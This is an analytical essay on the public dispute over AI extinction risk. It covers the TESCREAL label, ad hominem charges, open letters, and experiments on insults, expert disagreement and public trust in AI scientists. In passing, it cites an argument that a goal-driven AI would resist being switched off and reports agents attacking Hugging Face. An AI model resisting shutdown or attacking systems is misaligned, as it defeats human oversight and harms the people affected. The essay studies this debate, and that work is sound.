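TESCREAL is a label for both people who build AI and people who worry about its risks. Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the term in 2023. DAIR's *TESCREAL* explains that the letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the list runs from older movements that wanted to improve humans with technology or settle space to newer ones concerned with clear reasoning, effective charity and the distant future.

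In the paper that introduced the term, Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and that racist, sexist and other discriminatory attitudes from that tradition remain widespread among those building it. They also say that the movement to build AGI uses talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity to avoid accountability. On their account, a company that promises utopia and a researcher who warns of extinction may belong to the same tradition.

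*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply by Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, asks whether the label is informative. It is informative about history if people in these movements read, funded and recruited one another. But it is a bad guide to what any of them now thinks about AI risk, because it covers both people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down. Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while in 2023, according to *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023), yet many effective altruists support the safety research that he calls a cult.

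The origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. Eugenicists helped to found modern statistics, and their methods still work. If Gebru and Torres's claim about eugenics is correct, it may explain why some people want to build AGI and whose interests they overlook, but it has no bearing on whether a sufficiently capable AI could escape human control. Gebru and Torres also recommend building systems for well-defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety procedures, instead of one machine that supposedly knows everything. That is a sensible engineering argument, and it does not depend on the history.

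Schneier and Sanders mention Musk's views on who should have children in a passage on the dangers of long-term thinking. A commenter raised a similar objection, asking what those views had to do with AI risk, and saw the mention as an attempt to discredit the concern by association.

### Insults, competence and motives

An ad hominem attack targets the person who makes a claim instead of the claim itself. The term covers three kinds of attack, though philosophy teachers often present it as simply a mistake. The first is a bare insult ("lunatic"), which gives the listener no reason to believe or disbelieve anything. The second is a claim that the speaker doesn't know enough to be reliable, and the third is a claim that she has a reason to mislead others or herself. These claims about competence and motive can be true and useful.

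The word "cult" can be pure abuse, a claim about competence (members believe whatever their leaders say) or a claim about motive (the leaders profit from their followers' fear). It helps to ask what would show the charge to be false. If the complaint is that people worried about AI ignore counterarguments, for example, we can check whether argument changes their minds. In the eight-week project that Rosenberg and colleagues ran, neither the concerned group nor the sceptics changed their estimates much, so if that were evidence of a cult, it would count equally against both groups.

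Charges of incompetence are often partly right. Hawking was a physicist with no special knowledge of machine learning, so his opinion on what neural networks will be able to do deserved little extra weight. But the same charge applies to a machine-learning engineer who is sure that society would notice a dangerous AI in time, because that depends on institutions as much as on software.

Motives in this dispute are hard to judge because nearly everyone has several. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's main AI research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, replied on social media that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Both may be right. Hinton evidently wasn't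 raising the alarm for commercial gain, so the fear is not only a commercial strategy, but some executives may still exaggerate the danger to get rules that burden their smaller competitors.

Schneier and Sanders likewise suggest that the regulations favoured by OpenAI and Meta would preserve the position of large companies. This is a good reason to read the proposed rules carefully, but it doesn't prove that they are bad. Seat-belt laws, for example, would be worth having even if seat-belt makers had lobbied for them.

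### When a motive matters

A speaker's motive matters when we have to take their word for something. Outsiders can't repeat an AI company's internal tests, so if the head of the company says the tests found no dangerous abilities, it is reasonable to ask what he would have said if they had found some.

Suppose we think a new system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The company head would certainly call a safe system safe, but there is an 80% chance he would call a dangerous one safe too. Hearing him call it safe should raise our confidence that it is safe only from 50% to about 56%, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.56. The same statement from an independent tester, who would call 95% of safe systems safe but only 20% of dangerous ones, should raise it to about 83%. The company head's statement may still be true, but his motive makes it nearly worthless as evidence because he would probably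 call the system safe either way.

A statement is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, even though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million (the company later said it would not take them). By Spence's reasoning, his refusal was an informative signal, because the sacrifice would be much harder for someone who didn't believe what he was saying. It is good evidence that Kokotajlo was sincere about what he saw inside the company, but much weaker evidence that his forecasts are right, since sincere people often make bad forecasts.

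A speaker's motive stops mattering when listeners can check the argument themselves. A safety researcher might argue that an AI with almost any goal would resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal while off. His salary may depend on people believing this, but anyone can look for a weak step, such as the assumption that the AI pursues a fixed goal. According to Schneier and Sanders, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that the danger won't arrive suddenly and that people will have time to change course. That argument depends on how quickly AI improves and how well people can detect its faults, and it would be just as strong or weak if a company had paid him to make it.

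Most of what the public hears lies somewhere between these cases. When Hinton or anyone else gives a p(doom), listeners can inspect some of the reasoning, but the number also reflects a judgement that nobody can fully check. The speaker's motive and competence are relevant to that judgement and to what the speaker leaves out. A person with an interest in the conclusion may give three sound arguments and omit a fourth that undermines them. Most of the public can't follow the argument at all and has to treat it as testimony, so it is quite reasonable for them to care who pays an expert, even when another expert should ignore it.

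### Signatures and prizes

An open letter is meant to win readers' belief or support partly because of who has signed it. The best-known one on AI risk is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including Hinton, his fellow researcher Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

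This was a good answer to the kind of challenge that Hamilton put to Combe. Anyone who claimed that no serious AI researcher feared extinction could now read the names of several who had risked their reputations by saying they did. But the list can't show how common the fear is, because outsiders don't know how many people the organisers asked or how many refused. If there are 20,000 active AI researchers, the organisers could find 350 signatories whether 2% or 60% of them agreed. A researcher's name may also be missing because she disliked the wording, was afraid of her employer or never opened the email.

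Surveys such as AI Impacts' have serious problems with non-response, but they are a much better guide to opinion in the field because they report how many people were invited and include the answers of people who disagree.

Signing a statement also commits a person only to what it says. The 2023 sentence gives no probability and proposes no policy, which probably helps explain why company heads could sign it and keep building more powerful systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a more demanding statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed both statements, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the first. Calling everyone who signed either one a "doomer" would hide this difference.

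The 2025 statement launched with more than 800 signatories, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The presence of both Prince Harry and Bannon is decent evidence that the concern crosses political lines, but it isn't evidence about computer science. Celebrities also can't help meet the statement's own condition of scientific agreement. Readers would need to know more about "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, before using its signatures as evidence of expert opinion, including what the text commits signatories to, whom the organisers approached and how many declined.

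The order in which people sign can matter too. Tosi and Warmke's examples of piling on include a person who announces her support for a petition after everyone else has agreed to it. The first well-known researchers to warn of extinction risked looking foolish, so their signatures were evidence of what they believed. Once a list has hundreds of respected names, signing it carries little risk, and in some circles it may be riskier not to sign.

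A major prize is better evidence of ability than a signature, because it is very hard to win one without exceptional work, but it is evidence only of the ability the judges assessed. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement. LeCun did not, and told the BBC that June that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". Deferring to the prizewinners therefore can't settle the dispute, because they disagree. Hinton's share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics doesn't settle it either, since that was also for work on neural networks and not for forecasting their effects on humanity.

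### How often it happens, and why

Nobody seems to have published a count of hostile language in disputes about AI risk, so its frequency is unknown. The examples above show that every camp uses it, but not which camp uses it most or whether it has become more common. Memorable insults also get repeated more often than polite disagreements, so any collection of examples makes the debate look more hostile than it was.

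*Why They Disagree* (2025) comes closest to a count of insults and claims to status. It breaks down what speakers said about AI risk into chains of reasoning and reports how many speakers made each argument. Six argued that complacency and denial are delaying work on safety. Two said that fiction and culture have conditioned people to fear AI, one said that talk of existential risk comes from male status anxiety, and one compared it to a new religion. These arguments are about what is wrong with the other side, but a speaker can make any of them politely, so the numbers don't show how often speakers insulted each other.

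Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found radical confrontation in fewer than 1% of the academic papers they examined, so the academic literature seems fairly calm. The rate on social media could be many times higher, because reviewers and editors discourage abuse in papers. A researcher could measure it by drawing a random sample of posts about AI risk by known participants and having two people who don't know the author's camp code each post for insults, claims about competence and claims about motive.

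Such a count would still not show why people insult each other. Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues (2019), in *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, compare grandstanding to lying. Two people may say the same untrue sentence, but only the one who means to deceive is lying. So they asked people about their own motives, in six studies of American students and adults with 296 to 2,519 participants at each stage. Those who reported stronger status-seeking motives for their moral talk also reported more conflict over politics and morality in daily life. The studies weren't about AI, and self-reports probably miss people who don't recognise such a motive or won't admit it.

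Philosophers disagree about whether observers can tell when someone is grandstanding. In a later book, Tosi and Warmke say that context, such as a speaker's character and tone of voice, often makes grandstanding seem obvious. Flowerree and Satta, in *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse*, think people are usually bad at spotting it, because we can't see other people's motives, tend to assume the worst of opponents, and on social media rarely know what prompted a remark. They recommend that we respond to the reasons a speaker gives and avoid concluding that she is grandstanding unless the evidence is unusually good.

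Flowerree and Satta are more convincing about the AI dispute because much of it consists of social media remarks about people in another camp, and they expect our judgement to be worst in those conditions. A signalling motive would explain many of the insults, but so would sincere anger at people who seem to be risking everyone's lives, or holding back a technology that could save them. For now, anyone who says that a particular researcher warns of extinction, or mocks the warning, to gain status is inferring a motive that nobody has observed.

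## Do insults, quarrels and warnings change public opinion?

When someone calls an AI researcher a doomer or a shill, the insult may damage the researcher, the person who says it, both or neither. Experiments can show which of these happens, whereas surveys can't. The experiments below on insults and on experts who contradict each other all come from other fields, such as medicine and ecology. But in several experiments on warnings about AI, alarming articles made readers more worried about it, at least when they were questioned a few minutes later.

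### Attacks on a scientist

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) compared attacks on scientists with criticism of their research. They ran the experiment first with 439 American psychology students and then with 199 American adults from an online panel. Everyone read 12 unfamiliar or invented claims about medicine, energy or climate, such as the claim that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Six of these claims stood alone, and each of the other six came with a sentence that criticised the research, the scientist or both. The researchers mixed in 12 other claims to hide the purpose of the experiment.

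Participants then rated the claim itself on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". The table shows how much each kind of criticism lowered the average rating, compared with the same claim shown alone.

| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 (*d* = 0.44) | 0.57 (*d* = 0.39) |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 (*d* = 0.51) | 0.67 (*d* = 0.50) |
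| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 (*d* = 0.58) | 0.93 (*d* = 0.65) |
| The scientist has a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 (*d* = 0.41) | 0.83 (*d* = 0.58) |
| The scientist's degree is from a university with low standards | 0.07 (*d* = 0.05) | 0.07 (*d* = 0.06) |
| Colleagues think the scientist is sloppy | 0.15 (*d* = 0.11) | 0.12 (*d* = 0.08) |

Cohen's *d* divides a difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary, so that we can compare experiments that use different scales. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

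Alleging a paid consultancy lowered the ratings about as much as alleging a missing control group, although only the missing control group is a fault in the evidence. Barnes and colleagues conclude that the two attacks on competence had no effect. A small effect seems more likely for the "sloppy" charge, because it lowered the ratings slightly in both samples. But attacks on honesty and motive clearly lowered them far more. Such attacks are common on anti-vaccine websites. Barnes and colleagues cite a count in which 91% of these sites claimed that medicine is full of conflicts of interest.

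If the same holds for AI, calling a scientist a "shill" should do more harm than calling them a "crank", and saying that safety researchers are paid to be afraid should do more harm than saying they don't understand the technology. But the effects are likely to be weaker in the real dispute, for two reasons. First, the participants read each accusation stated as fact, and in the fabrication examples an official ethics committee had established it. In the AI dispute, the accusation usually comes from an opponent, who may have ulterior motives. Second, the participants knew nothing else about the scientist or the subject, so one sentence could change their view considerably. It should have less effect on someone who has followed Geoffrey Hinton's warnings for three years and knows much more.

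*Hot topics in science communication* (König and Jucks, 2019) found that aggressive language in a scientific debate makes a speaker seem less trustworthy and his information less credible. Barnes and colleagues tested only accusations in neutral language, so their results are compatible with this finding. An accusation can lower belief in the target's claim while an aggressive tone lowers trust in the accuser. A bare insult contains no charge of fraud or bias, so it may well harm the person who uses it more than its target. Calmly pointing out that a rival owns shares in an AI company would probably damage the rival more and carry less risk for the speaker.

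Readers may also misjudge the tone of a scientific argument if they don't know that scientists often criticise each other's methods bluntly. For this reason, *Keep Calm in Heated Debates* (2021), a study of how prospective teachers perceive neutral and uncivil disputes between experts, recommends that teacher training cover the methodological and social conventions of science.

### Experts who contradict each other

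Most public disagreement between scientists is politer than this. A typical news article quotes one scientist making a claim and another doubting it. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested experimentally how much it matters who the doubter is.

Each participant read 16 news items of about 50 words, based on real headlines from *Nature* and *Science*. One reported that moonlit nights lead a species of swift to fly higher. In every item, one scientist made a claim and another person of the same rank called it debatable. The researchers varied whether the critic worked in the relevant field and whether the critic had a vested interest, such as a rival theory to defend or a job at a company that the finding could hurt. Participants rated the *first* scientist's trustworthiness from 0 to 10.

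| Sample | Critic is an expert on the subject | Critic is an expert on something else | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 Australian students | 5.83 | 6.54 | *d* = 0.39 |
| 110 people online, from 22 countries | 6.03 | 6.55 | *d* = 0.26 |
| 105 Australian adults online | 6.55 | 7.05 | *d* = 0.27 |

Criticism from a relevant expert lowered ratings of the first scientist by 0.5 to 0.7 points more than criticism from someone outside the field. It also lowered belief in the claim by 0.3 to 0.65 points. Only participants who did well on a test of scientific knowledge or reasoning took the critic's field into account when judging the first scientist.

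The critic's vested interest mattered much less. Students trusted the first scientist slightly more when the critic had one (6.32 against 6.05, *d* = 0.15), but the other two samples showed no difference. The Australian adults trusted the *critic* less when he had a vested interest (3.96 against 4.95), but they did not trust the first scientist any more. Some of them may have missed the vested interest. They were right about whether the critic had one on an average of 12 of the 16 items, compared with 14 for expertise.

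Australian adults trusted a critic from the wrong field far less than one from the right field (3.39 against 5.52, *d* = 0.93), whereas Barnes and colleagues found that attacks on competence had almost no effect. The experiments probably tested different kinds of competence. A chemist with a degree from a poor university is still speaking about his own subject, unlike a microbiologist who comments on evolutionary ecology.

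This makes the argument over who counts as an expert on AI risk more important. Participants could easily see that a microbiologist isn't an ecologist, but no profession covers every part of the risk of extinction from AI. If one camp persuades the public that only people who build AI systems are experts on that risk, criticism from everyone else may lose much of its effect.

The experiment can't show how much disagreement itself reduces trust in a scientist, because every item included a critic. Van Antwerpen and colleagues conclude that disagreement can reduce trust, but their data show only that one kind of critic reduces it more than another. Including items without a critic would have let them measure the effect of disagreement itself. They also chose politically neutral claims that few people feel strongly about, such as how high swifts fly.

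Disagreement can affect support for policies as well as trust. In a 2014 survey experiment, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even a modest amount of scientific dissent reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. The same may not happen with AI. Dissenters on environmental problems are usually a minority who doubt a danger that most scientists accept. AI researchers have no such consensus, and a dissenter may think the danger is greater than others do. Hearing that experts disagree about extinction might lead one person to think the rules can wait and another to think that nobody should build AI that might cause it until the experts are surer.

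People's reactions also depend on why they think experts disagree. Van Antwerpen and colleagues summarise surveys by Nathan Dieckmann and others on how the public explains conflicting scientific forecasts. People who had less education, scored lower on tests of cognitive ability or said they knew less about the subject were more likely to blame incompetence. People with more education and higher scores were more likely to mention the complexity of the subject, chance and the experts' biases. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable were more likely to blame only bias.

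These surveys weren't about AI, and they show only which traits and explanations go together. But they suggest that the effect of a quarrel between Hinton and Yann LeCun could depend on how listeners explain it. Someone who thinks the future of AI is simply hard to predict can doubt both men's forecasts and still trust them, while someone who thinks one of them must be lying or incompetent has a reason to trust at least one of them less. Education may not protect trust, since better-educated people were more likely to see bias, and charges of bias did the most damage in the experiment by Barnes and colleagues.

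### Do extinction warnings distract from other harms?

*Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public arguments about risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today", repeating the familiar charge that such talk is a distraction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited online, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers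 used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. A dash means the article gives no result for that study.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
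| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happens (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Five of the six figures in the other three rows are positive, whereas they should be negative if the headlines had also distracted people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few would probably look true by luck. After they adjusted for this, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 in the second are clearly different from zero.

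The exception, −0.42, just misses the usual threshold for significance after the adjustment (*p* = 0.051). It was probably chance, because the third study, which was larger, found no such effect. But the third study wasn't an exact repeat, since all of its participants were American and half of those in the second were British. The effect is also plausible, since bias or job loss could seem less serious to someone who had just read about the end of humanity.

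Participants in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. Similarly, few of the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk as their main worry.

Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that reading about extinction makes a person care less about bias or misinformation. But a person can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, while governments and foundations have to choose because money spent on one research programme is not available for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether extinction warnings affect funding, regulation and which experts officials consult.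 Records of grants and parliamentary hearings would be better evidence on this than another survey experiment.

### Do warnings increase support for rules?

Longer articles can change opinions about AI more broadly. In May 2024, American researchers ran an experiment with about 3,000 adults from an online panel that matched the population by age, gender, education, region and race. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on the dangers of AI, another read a similar article on its benefits, and a control group read only a definition. The dangers included surveillance, errors and harm to schooling, so the experiment did not mainly test extinction warnings.

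On a seven-point scale, the alarming article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, education and other areas of life by 0.80 points, while the hopeful one raised them by only 0.40. The alarming article also increased support for federal regulation of AI by 0.21 points, and the hopeful one did not reduce it. The articles changed expectations much more than support for regulation, perhaps partly because many Americans already supported regulation before reading them.

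The alarming article also reduced what the researchers call "trust in science" by 0.22 points. They measured this by asking whether science overcomes problems or replaces old problems with new ones. Someone could choose the second answer because she trusts the scientists who have warned her about new problems, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that people will be less receptive to scientists' warnings.

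A flaw in the experiment may affect all these figures. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but they could not apply this rule to the control group, which had no article. Those who remained in the other two groups may therefore have been more patient or more interested in AI to begin with than the control group.

Short messages seem to do much less. In an earlier American experiment, support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no message, 59% among those who read one sentence about its benefits, and 55% among those who read one sentence about its dangers, including the possible end of humanity. A headline is probably closer to these one-sentence messages than to a 400-word article, but people may see hundreds of such headlines in a year, and none of these experiments shows the effect of repeated exposure.

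Weaker evidence also comes from focus groups that Engagious, an American research firm, ran with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants used dials to react to a script as they heard it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name a sponsor or say how many people took part. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The firm says this account persuaded people much more.

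A real incident may plausibly persuade people more than a company leader's opinion does, especially if they suspect his motives. But Engagious made other changes to the script at the same time, replacing the argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes, or the choice of participants, could explain the difference in response. The firm was also looking for a script that would win support for safety rules, and it doesn't report how large the effect was. More surprisingly, participants in the first round supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is typical, campaigners may not need to convince people of the risk of extinction to win support for rules such as mandatory reporting of incidents.

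Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. Harvard's Division of Science and library hosted the event with the Harvard Book Store. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the talk.

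Before the talk, these 89 people gave an average probability of 50.5% that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Afterwards the average was 56.9%. A third of them raised their estimates, 7% lowered them and the rest did not change them. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

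Kestin and Soares correctly report that the overall rise is very unlikely to be chance, but this doesn't show that the arguments caused it. There was no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker may give the answer he would like, even anonymously. The audience was also far more worried than most people before the talk. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The survey therefore shows little about how the wider public would react, and it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

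### Does taking sides cost scientists trust?

The experiments suggest that scientists rarely lose credibility with the public when they say what should be done as well as what they have found, though many fear they will. In *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2023) showed 1,526 American adults a social media post about a study of face masks and COVID-19. Half saw only the finding that masks could reduce infections and deaths. The other half also saw the study's recommendation that everyone in the country start wearing masks immediately.

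The researchers expected the recommendation to reduce trust, but it didn't. Average trust in science and scientists was 3.72 out of 5 in both groups. The scientist's credibility was 4.96 out of 7 with the recommendation and 4.87 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, the recommendation could have lowered credibility by at most 0.06 points, which would hardly matter.

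An average effect of zero could hide gains among some people and losses among others. On one of the five measures, trust in further information from the same author, the effect depended on politics. According to the fitted model, the recommendation raised trust by about a quarter of a point among the most liberal people and lowered it by about the same amount among the most conservative. Agley and colleagues rightly treat this as a hint, because one such result in five could easily be due to chance. Participants' politics mattered far more than the recommendation. With or without it, the most conservative people trusted the author between two and three points less than the most liberal people did.

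The subject of a warning may matter more than whether it includes advice. Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, gave 808 American adults an extract from an opinion article by a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. He warned about flu, severe weather, climate change or marijuana, and recommended no policy. On an eight-point scale, people rated him 0.56 points less credible when he warned about marijuana than when he warned about flu (roughly 0.4 standard deviations), and 0.33 points less credible for climate change than for flu (roughly 0.2). His credibility did not clearly differ between the climate change and severe weather warnings.

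People also guessed his politics from his subject. They thought he was more conservative when he warned about marijuana and more liberal when he warned about climate change. Conservatives who saw him as conservative found him more credible, while liberals who saw him that way found him less credible.

Vraga and colleagues attribute the scientist's loss of credibility to controversy, but people may also have thought his claims about marijuana were wrong. Almost everyone agrees that flu can be dangerous, and a scientist seems more credible when he tells people what they already believe. Both explanations would apply to AI. A researcher who warns about extinction may lose some credibility even if she never mentions a law because, unlike AI-assisted fraud, extinction is not a danger most people believe in.

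The effect of advocacy on trust can also depend on the policy. In *Advocacy*, Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) review research on climate scientists, which mostly finds that they can support policies without losing credibility with the public. Supporting new nuclear power plants may be an exception. Advocacy may also make scientists seem somewhat less objective even when people trust them as much as before. Presenting policies as options instead of necessities may increase trust. By analogy, an AI researcher probably risks little by calling for safety tests, which few people oppose, and more by calling for a halt to all advanced AI, though nobody seems to have tested this.

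Scientists may have more to fear from their colleagues than from the public. Messling and colleagues interviewed 47 people who research or communicate climate science in the United States and Britain. Some worried most about losing the respect of other scientists, who judge their research and can help or harm their careers. Others thought warning the public was part of their job. Public opinion experiments can't measure the risk to scientists' careers, which may keep some AI researchers quiet even if the public would listen to them.

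### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have shown the public a warning from an AI scientist and then varied how another AI scientist responds. In the AI experiments above, people mostly read news articles or headlines, so the results don't show how much the messenger matters. An online experiment on AI's environmental effects did vary the messenger, and found that it made hardly any difference whether a scientist or a journalist was speaking. But disputes over energy use are much less personal than disputes over extinction, and the experiment didn't include an opposing speaker. Field randomly assigned warnings about advanced technology to AI experts, but those experts were reading the warnings, not giving them.

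The missing experiment would give a representative sample one short article in which a named AI researcher warns that AI could cause human extinction. Some participants would read only the warning. Others would also read a response from a second AI researcher, who would disagree politely, call the first a doomer, or calmly point out that her salary depends on people being afraid. Two further versions would have no critic. In one, the first researcher would also call for mandatory safety tests, and in the other, for a ban on more powerful systems. Participants would then rate their trust in each researcher, estimate the risk, and say whether they support particular rules. Comparing the warning alone with the polite disagreement would measure the effect of disagreement itself, which van Antwerpen and colleagues could not do. Comparing the polite critic with the insulting one would show whether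 the attacker or the target loses more trust.

Such an experiment would need about 700 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.15. Six versions would therefore need about 4,200 people, fewer than half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Questioning the same people again a month later would show whether any effects last.

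## How far does the public trust AI scientists?

How much people already trust a scientist partly determines how much an insult or a rival's criticism can hurt her. Most people trust scientists in general fairly well. Americans trust AI scientists clearly less, and they have more doubts about whose interests AI research serves than about the researchers' ability. Political views make surprisingly little difference to how they rate AI scientists. But "AI scientists" can mean people who build AI systems or people who warn about them, and the public may trust one group much more than the other.

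### Scientists in general

Between November 2022 and August 2023, Cologna and colleagues surveyed people in 68 countries using the same translated questionnaire. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and no country's average was low. People rated scientists' competence highest (4.02), followed by integrity (3.58), benevolence (3.55) and openness (3.33). Many had no firm view. When asked how honest most scientists are, for example, 31% chose the middle of the scale, while 57% thought they were honest and 11% thought they were dishonest.

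Averages like these can rank countries only if the questions work the same way in each country, a property called measurement invariance. Suppose people in two countries trust scientists equally, but in one the word for "honest" implies a higher standard, or people tend to avoid the top of any scale. That country will get a lower score.

Researchers test for invariance in steps. Configural invariance means that the same questions group together in every country. Metric invariance means that an equal rise in trust raises the answers by the same amount in every country. Scalar invariance also requires people with equal trust to give the same answers on average, whichever country they live in. A bathroom scale that starts at two kilograms can show that someone has gained weight, but not that she is heavier than a neighbour who uses a different scale. Comparing the average trust of two countries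 requires scalar invariance for the same reason.

Cologna and colleagues compared countries' average trust scores even though they acknowledged that their scale had only configural invariance. Yang and Ma (2026), in *The Fragility of Global Comparisons of Perceived Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed the data and found metric but not scalar invariance. They recalculated the scores using alignment, which estimates how differently each question works in each country and adjusts for it. This changed the rankings of 62 of the 68 countries. Uruguay fell 15 places and South Korea 11, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo rose 12 and Cameroon 10.

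This is less damaging than it sounds, because most of the moves were modest. When many countries have similar scores, almost any change to the calculation will move most of them by a place or two. Alignment also failed for integrity and benevolence, so the new ranking covers only competence and openness, and some countries may have moved because half of the original scale was missing. Kazakhstan and Russia, where Cologna and colleagues had found relatively low trust, came last in the new ranking. Even so, it would be unwise to give much weight to whether a country ranks 20th or 30th.

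Cologna and colleagues had also found less trust among people with populist attitudes to science, who prefer the common sense of ordinary people to the claims of academic elites. This link disappeared when Yang and Ma's reanalysis accounted for people's other attitudes to science. However, the new trust scores leave out benevolence, so they don't reflect part of the populist complaint, that scientists don't act in the public's interest.

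Trends within one country mostly avoid the problem, because people answer the same questions in the same language each time. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, report that 77% of the 5,111 American adults Pew surveyed in October 2025 were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public's interest, down from 87% in April 2020 but up from 73% in October 2023. Republicans account for nearly all of the fall. The share of Republicans with this confidence dropped from 85% in April 2020 to 63% in December 2021 and was 65% in the latest survey, compared with 90% of Democrats.

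The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found a similar level of trust in February 2026. Of 1,650 American adults, 70% trusted scientists at least a moderate amount to act in the best interest of "people like you", though only 32% trusted them a lot or a great deal. The 70% is close to the 72% of two years earlier. The centre's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026) shows that the share who agreed that scientists are trustworthy was also the same in February 2026 as in February 2024, at 55%, but had been 67% in February 2023.

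### How Annenberg measured trust in AI scientists

The best evidence on trust in AI scientists comes from the same centre. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) used its surveys to compare AI scientists with climate scientists and scientists in general. The centre repeatedly surveys a panel of American adults that the research company SSRS drew from a larger random sample. In early 2023, it asked which media people used. It then asked about climate science in November 2023 (1,538 people), and about both AI science and science in general in February 2024 (1,555) and February 2025 (1,716).

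Only about half of each sample rated AI scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024) shows that 779 people rated "scientists working on artificial intelligence" in February 2024, while the rest rated "scientists". In 2025, 859 people rated scientists in general, so about as many rated AI scientists. These samples are still large enough to show the main differences.

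The Factors Assessing Science's Self-Presentation (FASS) scale has 13 items, which form five factors. The table gives the average scores from 1 to 5, and a higher score is always more favourable to the scientists.

| Factor | Item | AI 2025 | Science in general 2025 | Gap | Climate 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | Are competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 | 3.83 |
| | Are trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 | 3.62 |
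| | Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 | 3.31 |
| Prudent | Don't feel superior to others | 2.70 | 2.75 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| | Don't create unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 | 2.99 |
| | Don't cut corners to get grants and publish | 2.80 | 2.91 | 0.11 | 3.12 |
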